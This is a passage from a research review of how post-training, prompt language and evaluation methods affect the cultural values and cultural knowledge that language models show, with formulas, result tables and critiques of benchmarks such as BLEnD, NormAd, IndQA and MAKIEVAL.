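The gain on NormAd also depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. With multilingual prompts, the 8-point gain occurred when the models answered directly, but markers lowered the score from 68.6 to 64.7 percent when the models reasoned in steps first. In English, markers raised the score by about 3 points without reasoning and lowered it by about 4 with it. Markers may therefore be of little use in models that routinely reason before they answer.

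The experiment also can't show which markers helped, because they covered subject, task, place and language as well as culture. Each result comes from a single run on one small model. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026), a method of selecting post-training data that raised cultural scores in one model family sometimes lowered them in another, so the experiment's results may not hold for other models.

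### One model before and after each stage

Testing the same model at successive stages gives more direct evidence than counting training data. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed the open model Llama 3.1 70B through the three stages of post-training that produced Tulu 3. At each stage, the model predicted how individual people in 12 countries had answered six questions from the World Values Survey, based on a description of about 60 words giving each person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook.

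Ziaei measured how varied the predictions were with the ratio

σ_r = σ_pred / σ_truth,

where σ_pred is the standard deviation of the model's answers and σ_truth that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions varied as much as people did, and 0 means that the model gave everyone the same answer. The Western group consists of Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other group is Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

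| Stage | σ_r, Western countries | σ_r, other countries | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After reasoning training | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

In this model, nearly all the narrowing happened during instruction tuning, and it was much greater for the non-Western countries. Preference training then restored a little of the variety, and reasoning training later removed about the same amount.

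The pretrained model's answers varied more than people's, so some of the lost variety may have been noise. But the distribution of its answers was also closer to people's. Ziaei measured the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match, which was 0.52 for the pretrained model and 0.71 after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have removed more than noise.

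Some narrowing is expected when a model gives its single best guess for each person. If 60 percent of people with the same description say yes and 40 percent say no, the best guess for all of them is yes. Ziaei estimated that an ideal guesser with these descriptions would have an average ratio of just 0.31. That figure was only slightly lower for non-Western countries than for Western ones, so this expected narrowing cannot explain why Tulu 3 lost so much more variety outside the West.

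The comparison has other weaknesses. All the prompts were in English, and the pretrained model received them in a different format because it could not follow a chat. Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller Chinese model, showed almost no difference between the two groups of countries, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Answers from GPT-4o and other commercial models also varied less than people's, but Ziaei could not compare these models with their pretrained versions.

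On one question, respondents rated whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o predicted 1 for every respondent in every country, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. An assistant has good reason to reject such violence when it gives its own view, but the task here was to predict people's answers, and the model seems to have given the approved answer instead.

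### Why instruction tuning has the largest effect

Tulu 3 is only one model, but Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a similar pattern in four small Llama and Qwen models. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at regular points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of instruction data had a large and early effect. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly raised that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Many WildChat answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and the Llama model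 apparently learned to do the same.

Preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values, so the data provided little signal for changing the model's values. When they built pairs of answers with clearly opposed values, preference training did shift the models. Some shifts were sizeable even with UltraFeedback, and one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

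Older evidence also suggests that preference training can have uneven effects. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but improved performance in several languages. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), Llama and Qwen models became more likely after post-training to let personal preference override a cultural norm, while other model families changed differently. The effect of post-training may therefore depend on the developer's data and aims.

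### Does reasoning training erase cultural knowledge?

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions before and after post-training and counted those that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Their results appear to show a serious loss of cultural knowledge, with "Culture" among the most forgotten categories. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost correct answers on 25 percent of the culture questions, compared with 11 percent of questions overall. Training a pretrained model to reason produced a similar pattern.

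But that category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The "liberal arts" category, which includes world religions and history, is closer to cultural knowledge. The same Llama model lost 7.6 percent and gained 9.8 percent in that category. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model that answers wrongly may still hold the fact but no longer recall it easily. Their results therefore provide little evidence that post-training erases knowledge of customs.

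Reasoning training seems to make a model's answers more uniform. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's 32 answers to the same prompt became more alike as training went on. Reasoning training may also affect which language a model answers in. In *OLA* (2026), which tested prompts that mix Korean and English, reasoning-trained models answered in English more often than preference-tuned ones. Neither result concerns cultural content, and a model that answers in English can still describe a Korean wedding accurately.

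### Narrowing through cultural training itself

Even training meant to make a model more cultural can reduce its range. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, took six small models that had already gone through post-training and trained them further on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They scored the similarity of two answers, y_i and y_j, on an ordered scale with k options as

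S = 1 − |y_i − y_j| / (k − 1).

On a five-point scale, for instance, answers of 2 and 4 have a similarity of 0.5. For questions whose answers have no order, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it was imitating. Diversity is the average of 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 100.

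Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points in all six models. Diversity scores, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11, compared with 37.9 for real people. The trained models also chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

The alignment score partly rewards this behaviour. Suppose that 60 percent of a group choose one of two unordered answers and 40 percent choose the other. A model that always gives the majority answer, and so never represents the minority, scores 60 on average, while a model that reproduces the real split without information about who holds which view scores 52 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

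## Comparing a model's values with survey data from different countries

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model could raise its alignment score by always giving the majority's answer. Different mistakes raise other scores, and two of these scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. Any claim that a model has American or Danish values therefore depends on how researchers questioned the model and calculated the match.

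### From a questionnaire to a score

Researchers start by choosing survey questions that make sense to ask a model. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, took 101 questions from the World Values Survey and left out those about local political parties, neighbourhoods or the respondent's own health. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, also reworded some, for example by changing "your life" to "human life", because models would probably refuse personal questions.

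Next, the researchers ask the model the questions, usually with a fixed list of answers. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probability (sampling), so its answers can vary. Researchers can also make it pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), which gives nearly the same answer on every run.

To obtain a distribution of a model's answers, researchers ask each question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability that the model gives to each option. Of the 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists, 10 skipped this step and used a single answer per question.

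The last step is to compare the model's answers with those of survey respondents. Suppose that half of a population chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, while a model always answers 3. Let p_k and q_k be the shares of the model's and the people's answers that fall on option k. The common measures give very different results:

- The mean squared difference, (1/n) Σ (m_q − h_q)², compares the model's average answer m_q with the population's average h_q on each of n questions. Both averages are 3, so the model gets a perfect 0.
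- The Wasserstein distance, Σ |F_k − G_k| / (K − 1), measures how far answers would have to move along a scale with K options. F_k and G_k are the shares of the model's and the people's answers at or below option k. The result is 0.5.
- The total variation distance, ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|, is the share of answers that would have to change, however far they move. The result is 1, the worst possible.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), heavily penalises answers that people rarely give. Nobody in this population chose 3, so the result is infinite.

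A model whose answers fall near the middle of every scale will look close to any country with moderate averages. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries clustered near the midpoint on nearly all of six dimensions. A small distance between a model and a country may therefore reflect the country's moderate averages more than the model's alignment with its values.

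Studies that use Hofstede's questionnaire add another calculation. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, calculated a model's power distance, for example, as

35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C,

where m07 is the average answer to question 7 and C is a constant that brings the scores into a range from 0 to 100. They then added up the gaps between the model's six scores and a country's. Because of the multipliers, a one-point change in the average answer to a single question can move a score by 35 points.

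None of these measures shows whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, treating each run of a model as one respondent. In one setup, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as other Western populations' were. But its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's are, and its correlations differed from Americans' by 1.62 on a measure where real populations differ from one another by 0.64 to 0.95.

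### Language ability and alignment in two model families

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model with better Danish, for example, also reflects Danish values better. The study covered English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), all from 2024 or earlier.

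The researchers asked each model to imagine someone interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise the interviews, rather than to give its own opinions. The prompt named no country, so language was the only clue to where the citizens lived. The 35 topics included abortion, divorce and confidence in the press. Five wordings of each topic and ten of the instructions made 1,750 possible prompts, and the researchers drew 300 of them for each model and language. Between 111 and 299 of each 300 responses were usable.

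GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. The value polarity score for a topic is

number in favour / (number in favour + number against).

If seven imagined Danes support a topic, two oppose it and one does neither, the score is 7/9, or 0.78. For real populations, the score is the share of respondents who took the favourable side in the World Values Survey or its European counterpart.

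Rystrøm and colleagues defined cultural alignment as Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of topics and d is the difference between a topic's rank in the population and its rank in the model. The table shows an invented example with four topics.

| | Population | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for topic 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
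| Support for topic 2 | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Support for topic 3 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Support for topic 4 | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Rank correlation with the population | | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mean squared difference from the population | | 0.025 | 0.055 |

Model A reverses the order of the last two topics, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Model B puts all four topics in the right order, so its ρ is 1, although it understates support for every topic. Its mean squared difference is more than twice Model A's. A model with a high rank correlation gets the relative popularity of different views right, but its estimates of how many people hold them may be far off.

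To separate the effect of language ability from that of noise, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

alignment = α + β₁ × self-consistency + β₂ × language ability + error,

where α varies by model and β₂ by model family and language. Language ability is a model's average score on three or four standard tests in the language. Self-consistency is the correlation between a model's value polarity scores when the same topics come up again in different prompts.

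For Gemma, better language ability went with better alignment in all four languages. The OpenAI models showed a clear positive relationship only in English.

| Language | OpenAI coefficient (β₂) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may improve alignment only up to a threshold, which the stronger OpenAI models had perhaps already passed. The evidence for this is weak because the study included only three models per family. In English, Danish and Dutch, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had nearly identical average test scores, less than half a point apart. The OpenAI results in these languages therefore depend mostly on comparing those two models with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which differs from them in much more than language ability. The study shows that alignment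 does not always improve with language ability, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

Self-consistency was a much stronger predictor of alignment, with a coefficient of 0.62. When the researchers resampled the human survey answers, the resulting scores correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' self-consistency was lower, especially outside English. Part of the link between self-consistency and alignment is statistical, because noisy scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. If a model's self-consistency is 0.3 and that of the human data is 0.8, even a model with exactly the right underlying values would be expected to reach a correlation of only about √(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.49. The best alignment in the study was around 0.4, so noise may account for much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. But a model could be consistent without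 matching Danish values, since it could give the same American answers every time.

The researchers also checked whether each model matched American values better than those of the countries where the language is native. All six models showed this US-centred bias in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In Dutch, the bias shrank as the Gemma models grew. In Danish, it was present in GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Gemma model but weaker in later or larger ones. The comparison depends on small differences, because most pairs of the countries studied had value polarity scores that correlated at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model that matches Americans well will usually match Danes fairly well too.

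### When wording and format change the answer

The low self-consistency in that study is an example of a wider problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the models' average answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format could therefore shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ.

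Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When they offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, but without that option its choices produced a ranking of countries. Neither format necessarily shows what the model values. Post-training may have taught it to answer neutrally whenever it can, while a forced choice could make a trivial tendency look like prejudice.

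The way a model generates its answers also affects the comparison. When the Mistral model Libovický tested reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling but 0.188 with greedy decoding. The most distant pair of human populations in the study, Germany and Iran, differed by 0.069. Depending on the decoding method, the same model's answers could therefore be as close to Americans' as a Western country's or further from them than Iran's. Libovický recommends letting models reason first, sampling dozens of answers and using several measures.

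People's survey answers also depend on wording, and Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Comparisons between models may also be reliable even if the scores themselves are not. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and scored the choices on two scales, from obedient to emancipative and from sacred to secular. Across all the models, 57 percent of choices were emancipative or secular when a model acted for a user, compared with 80 percent when it judged someone else's behaviour.

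The models' ranking was more stable than their scores. For the 11 models that took the test in both English and Russian, the rank correlation between the two languages was 0.90 on the first scale and 0.79 on the second. Between different roles, the average correlation was only 0.65 on the first scale and 0.35 on the second. Didenko and colleagues did not test different wordings of the scenarios. The emancipative or secular choice also came second in 91.5 percent of the items whose direction they could identify, so a model that favours second options could get a stable, high score. The objection about option order therefore still applies to their results.

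### Multiple choice and ordinary use

Users usually ask an assistant for advice or a piece of writing, and a model may express different values there than when it rates its confidence in the press from 1 to 4 for a survey. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, concludes that results from questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended conversations. Didenko and colleagues cite one comparison in which the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its written responses to situations was 0.04. But they also cite a study that found multiple-choice and open-ended answers fairly consistent, so it is unclear how large the difference usually is.

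Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) replaced survey questions with dilemmas in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* because direct questions often drew neutral or cautious answers. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to each course of action. Rystrøm and colleagues' imagined interviews are another alternative to survey questions, but they test how a model portrays a population, which may differ from what the model would advise a user to do.

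In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ordinary writing tasks, such as news articles and editorials, on 14 topics in 16 languages. They asked each model to write in favour of a position, against it and neutrally. For each model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart and used it to place the neutral texts between them. The position of these texts, the "neutral point", shows which side the supposedly neutral writing resembles more.

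Models' positions were still unstable in open-ended writing. In the neutral texts, 88 percent of the variation in position was between texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output almost deterministic, did not change that share, so most of the variation came from differences between the prompts. A single article on immigration is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual position.

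### What a national average hides

Even a stable score usually compares a model with a whole country, and a national average hides disagreement within that country. Measures that compare whole distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, account for this disagreement, but only if researchers collect enough of the model's answers to show how much they vary.

Models often produce too little variety to pass such a test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) sampled models' answers to everyday prompts in sets of four. On average, only 15 percent of the sets included any answer that expressed traditional values. People with traditional views live in every country, so this affects some users even where a model closely matches the national average. The finding does not establish whether a model should reproduce a population's disagreements.

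### Newer models in different languages

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models came closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, although all the prompts were in English. Arora and colleagues found that changing the language of a question changed a model's answers, but didn't bring them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. Audits from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that both of these older findings mostly still hold.

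The most direct evidence comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who tested four models in seven languages. They took each model's answer in English, B, as a baseline and compared it with the answer to another prompt, R. If H is the distribution of human answers and d is a distance from 0 to 1, the movement towards people's answers is

d(B, H) − d(R, H).

A positive number means that the new prompt brought the model closer to the population.

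| Model | Distance answers moved when only the language changed | Movement towards speakers of that language | Movement when asked to predict the answer of a person from a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved the models' answers by more than a third of their original distance from people's answers, but rarely brought them closer overall. The last column suggests that the models had some knowledge of national differences that changing the language alone did not bring out. The 21,008 responses amount to one per question for each model, prompt type and country. A single answer can't match the range of views in a divided population, so even a well-informed model's answers would have differed somewhat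 from people's.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which covers ten models and 11 languages. Naming a culture in the prompt improved alignment more than using its language, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance, regardless of where their developers were based.

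Chinese models help test whether a developer's location affects a model's values. Luther and Brown ran Hofstede's questionnaire in English and Chinese on six models. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, both Chinese, scored closer to the United States than to China in both languages, as did GPT-5. GPT-4.1 was an exception and came close to China when the questions were in Chinese. On average, switching from English to Chinese reduced a model's total distance from China across Hofstede's six dimensions from 225 to 191 points, which is still large. Rystrøm and colleagues question whether Hofstede's formulas, which researchers calibrated on people, apply to models.

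In other recent audits, the effect of language varied by model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that GPT and DeepSeek models each differed significantly between English and Chinese on two of Hofstede's dimensions, but it found no significant difference in most other comparisons. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from 0 (its answers when playing an American) to 1 (its answers when playing a Saudi). With no role to play, JEV scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. By contrast, *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same dilemmas about Chinese social values drew different answers in six languages, and that the size of the difference depended on the model.

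The language of a prompt can also shift different models' advice in opposite directions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When users named their country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Both shifts are small, and after a correction for testing three models, Claude's would be borderline significant and Gemini's would not be significant.

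The same audit reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values, but this figure is doubtful. Jeripity Venkata treats question 75 of the World Values Survey as a measure of gender roles, and Amayuelas and colleagues list it under education. In the survey round that both studies use, the question is about confidence in universities. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between languages, which doesn't rely on the survey.

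Amayuelas and colleagues found the strongest effect of language. Excluding variation between prompts, language and its interaction with topic explained 62 percent of the differences in the neutral point, while all effects involving the choice of model explained 12 percent. No language leaned consistently to one side. Japanese texts, for instance, were closer than those in any other language to the case against democracy, but also to the case for AI regulation. The pattern was similar across models, so switching to another developer's model would not remove it.

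This pattern did not detectably match the values of the languages' speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues could compare 11 topics with the World Values Survey and found no significant correlation on any of them, although with 16 languages only a strong correlation would have shown up. Spanish and Russian had the most similar patterns. Some of the apparent difference between languages may also come from word choice in the translated prompts, since each phrase had only one translation. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language.

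## Testing cultural knowledge, social norms and open-ended writing

Survey questions about values have no correct answers, so researchers can only measure how closely a model's answers match people's. Questions about daily life are easier to mark. For example, people who grew up in Ethiopia can say whether a model has correctly named a snack that preschoolers eat there. But the score still depends on who wrote the questions and how strictly the researchers marked the answers.

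### What the main tests ask

The snack question comes from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a test of everyday knowledge. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers dropped questions that made sense in only one country and put the remaining 500 to about five people from each place. A model's short answer counts as correct if any of those people gave it. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries.

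*NormAd* (2024) tests etiquette by asking models whether someone's behaviour in a short scenario is socially acceptable. For instance, a scenario could describe a guest who brings four small gifts to a Malaysian Chinese home. Models receive either the name of the country, the country and a general value, or the specific rule (here, that gifts should come in even numbers but never in fours). Comparing these conditions helps show whether a model doesn't know a custom or can't apply it. One version of OLMo 7B had an F1 score of 0.46 with only the country and 0.74 with the rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 0.33 to 0.36, so it did poorly even when it was given the rule.

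BBQ tests for stereotypes. Questions like the one about the two women at a courthouse leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is that the answer is unknown. Another version of each question adds that information, so a model can't do well by always declining to answer.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) translates MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in subjects such as law, medicine and history. It also marks which questions depend on cultural knowledge, so that researchers can score them separately. A question on the United States Constitution, for example, would depend on such knowledge.

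IndQA is OpenAI's test of knowledge about Indian culture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), the question writers included a Marathi journalist, a Tamil poet and a chess grandmaster. They wrote in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, an expert also wrote weighted criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. Another model then checks the tested model's answer against these criteria. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 70 percent.

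| Test | Who wrote the items | Size | Languages | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, short answers | Native speakers from 16 places | 15,000 | 13 | 59.5% (GPT-4.1, on new places) |
| BLEnD, multiple choice | The same people | 37,557 | English | 94.8% (best competition system, on new places) |
| NormAd | Researchers, with a language model, from Cultural Atlas | About 2,600 | English | 70.8% (Tiny Aya) |
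| BBQ | Researchers | About 58,000 | English | 67.0% (Tiny Aya) |
| Global MMLU | Exam writers, then translators | About 14,000 per language | 42 | 53.5% (Tiny Aya) |
| IndQA | 261 Indian experts | 2,278 | 12 | Below 40% (GPT-5) |

The Tiny Aya scores come from Sahu and colleagues' experiments with that small model, so they don't show how a leading model would do.

### Which tests models have nearly solved

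Multiple-choice questions no longer separate the best models well. In November 2025, OpenAI called MMMLU, another translation of MMLU, saturated. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are nearly saturated too. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-place combinations for a public competition. On the newly added places, the best system averaged 94.8 percent, and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 92.7 percent with a simple prompt.

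Short answers were much harder. GPT-4.1 and the top-ranked system both averaged 59.5 percent, although that system used the newer GPT-5.2 and looked up relevant passages for each question. GPT-4.1's scores varied widely between places.

| Place and local language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
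| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-4.1 did better in French than in English on questions about France, but worse in Irish than in English on questions about Ireland. Myung and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that models did better in the local language when it had plenty of digital text and better in English when it had little. A low score in Irish therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the facts.

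The multiple-choice version is easier because a model that can't name a typical Moroccan breakfast may still rule out a Japanese one. Strict marking also lowers the short-answer scores. Ousidhoum and colleagues required the same words as the correct answer, apart from accents and word endings, because a looser comparison might accept "cake" when the right answer was "croissant". But when one team asked people to mark its system's Persian answers, the human markers scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the software had.

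The original BLEnD questions may now be of little use for comparing new models. They have been public since 2024, and two systems in the competition had perfect scores on the questions about China. Ousidhoum and colleagues based their main results on the new places because they think models such as GPT-5 and Gemini may have been trained on the original questions.

GPT-5 scored below 40 percent on IndQA at its launch, according to the technology site Parameter. But OpenAI made the test hard for its own models by trying each question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and keeping only those that most of them failed. The score therefore doesn't measure what share of ordinary questions about India GPT-5 would get wrong, and OpenAI cautions that the selection may put its models at a disadvantage against competitors'. The result is also a year old, and stronger models have come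 out since.

### What a translated test brings with it

Translating an English test is cheap and gives researchers the same questions in every language, but it also keeps the original subject matter. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, which found that about 28 percent of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge and that accounting for this can change how models rank. A model could therefore rank higher in Malay ability because it knows more about American law.

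The choice of task can also reflect the interests of a different culture. Oh and colleagues cite the task of judging whether beer reviews are positive, which is of little interest where alcohol is illegal. Few tests cover polishing English written by second-language speakers, although millions of people need this.

Smaller conventions can also survive translation. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 English benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms made up between 62 and 94 percent of the matches. Translation removes the spelling differences but usually keeps miles and dollars. With spelling excluded, American forms were still the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, including 83 percent of the matches in GSM8K, the source of the translated mathematics test MGSM.

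Nayeem and Rafiei also checked whether a valid answer in another format would lose marks. They took answers that had received full marks on DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time. The exact-match score fell from 100 to 33.3 percent. The sample was small and the margin of error was almost 30 points, but even the smallest drop within that margin is a large penalty for writing a date in the British way. On TruthfulQA, such changes hardly affected which answers counted as correct.

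Tests written by native speakers avoid much of this but have their own drawbacks. BLEnD dropped questions that applied to only one country, which made places comparable but lost some of the most distinctive customs. IndQA's experts could write about whatever mattered in their region, so its questions differ between languages, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages such as Tamil and Punjabi. The newer parts of BLEnD fall between the two approaches, with local people answering questions that were mostly translated from the originals. Some questions didn't fit, and a Bulgarian asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival could answer that the question did not apply.

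Translation remains common even in new cultural tests. *CulturALL* (2026) used GPT-4o to translate every item not already in the target language. This is risky for a cultural test because the most important words often have no equivalent.

### Measuring culture in free text

People often ask models for stories or emails, which have no list of correct answers. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic way to study such writing. They asked seven models for texts of about 50 words, such as one about a person from the United States reading a favourite book. The study covered 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics, with 500 responses for each combination. GPT-4o-mini picked out the books, dishes or other items in each text, and software matched them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item the same number in every language.

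The researchers then calculated four measures:

- Granularity is how specific the items are. In a simple version, a book title scores 1 and a genre scores 0.
- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Culture specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
- Culture consensus compares two languages. It is the number of items that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either.

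The paper illustrates them with these responses to the prompt about an American reader.

| Language | Books in the responses | Granularity | Diversity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | *To Kill a Mockingbird* (twice), *The Great Gatsby* | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| German | *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea*, *The Hobbit* | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice*, "science fiction novel" | 0.67 | 3 | 0 |

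English and German share one book out of four, so their consensus is 0.25. These values follow from the definitions, but the paper's diagram shows 0.33 for the Chinese specificity and 0.5 for the consensus, apparently by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues found that models tended to show more cultural awareness in English than in other languages, but this result may reflect the measures as much as the models. The specificity measure counts *The Hobbit* as an error, although many Americans love it, and it would give a perfect score to a model that had every Chinese character eat Peking duck. A local dish without a Wikidata entry earns no credit. The study also excluded Hausa and Yoruba because the open models wrote so poorly in those languages, which probably removed the lowest scores.

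Most of these prompts name a country, but users often don't mention theirs. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), models saw a conversation with hints about where the user came from, then answered a question about a picture in suitable units. After one hint, the best models could identify the user's background about 80 percent of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. Stating the background outright narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. A model can evidently recognise a user's culture without using that knowledge in its answer, so a test that checks only recognition will overestimate cultural awareness.

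### Whether reasoning makes up for missing knowledge

A model that reasons first has more opportunity to use such hints, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models recall stored facts. In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning also improves cultural understanding. They divided culture into 140 detailed topics, from festivals to family structure, and used GPT-4o to extract information about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures from web pages. A model then turned this information into about 11,000 questions per culture and language. The questions cover facts and the meanings of customs, and some are built on a misconception or combine several facts.

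DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a good comparison because both are built on the same pretrained model, but only R1 was trained to reason at length before answering.

| Questions | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in English | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in Spanish | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Chinese culture, in English | 79.4% | 83.7% |
| Chinese culture, in Chinese | 67.5% | 87.0% |

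The reasoning model did much better on Chinese culture in Chinese but slightly worse on Spanish-speaking cultures in English. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning does not by itself make a model more culturally competent. This is what one would expect if reasoning mainly recovers facts the model has already stored.

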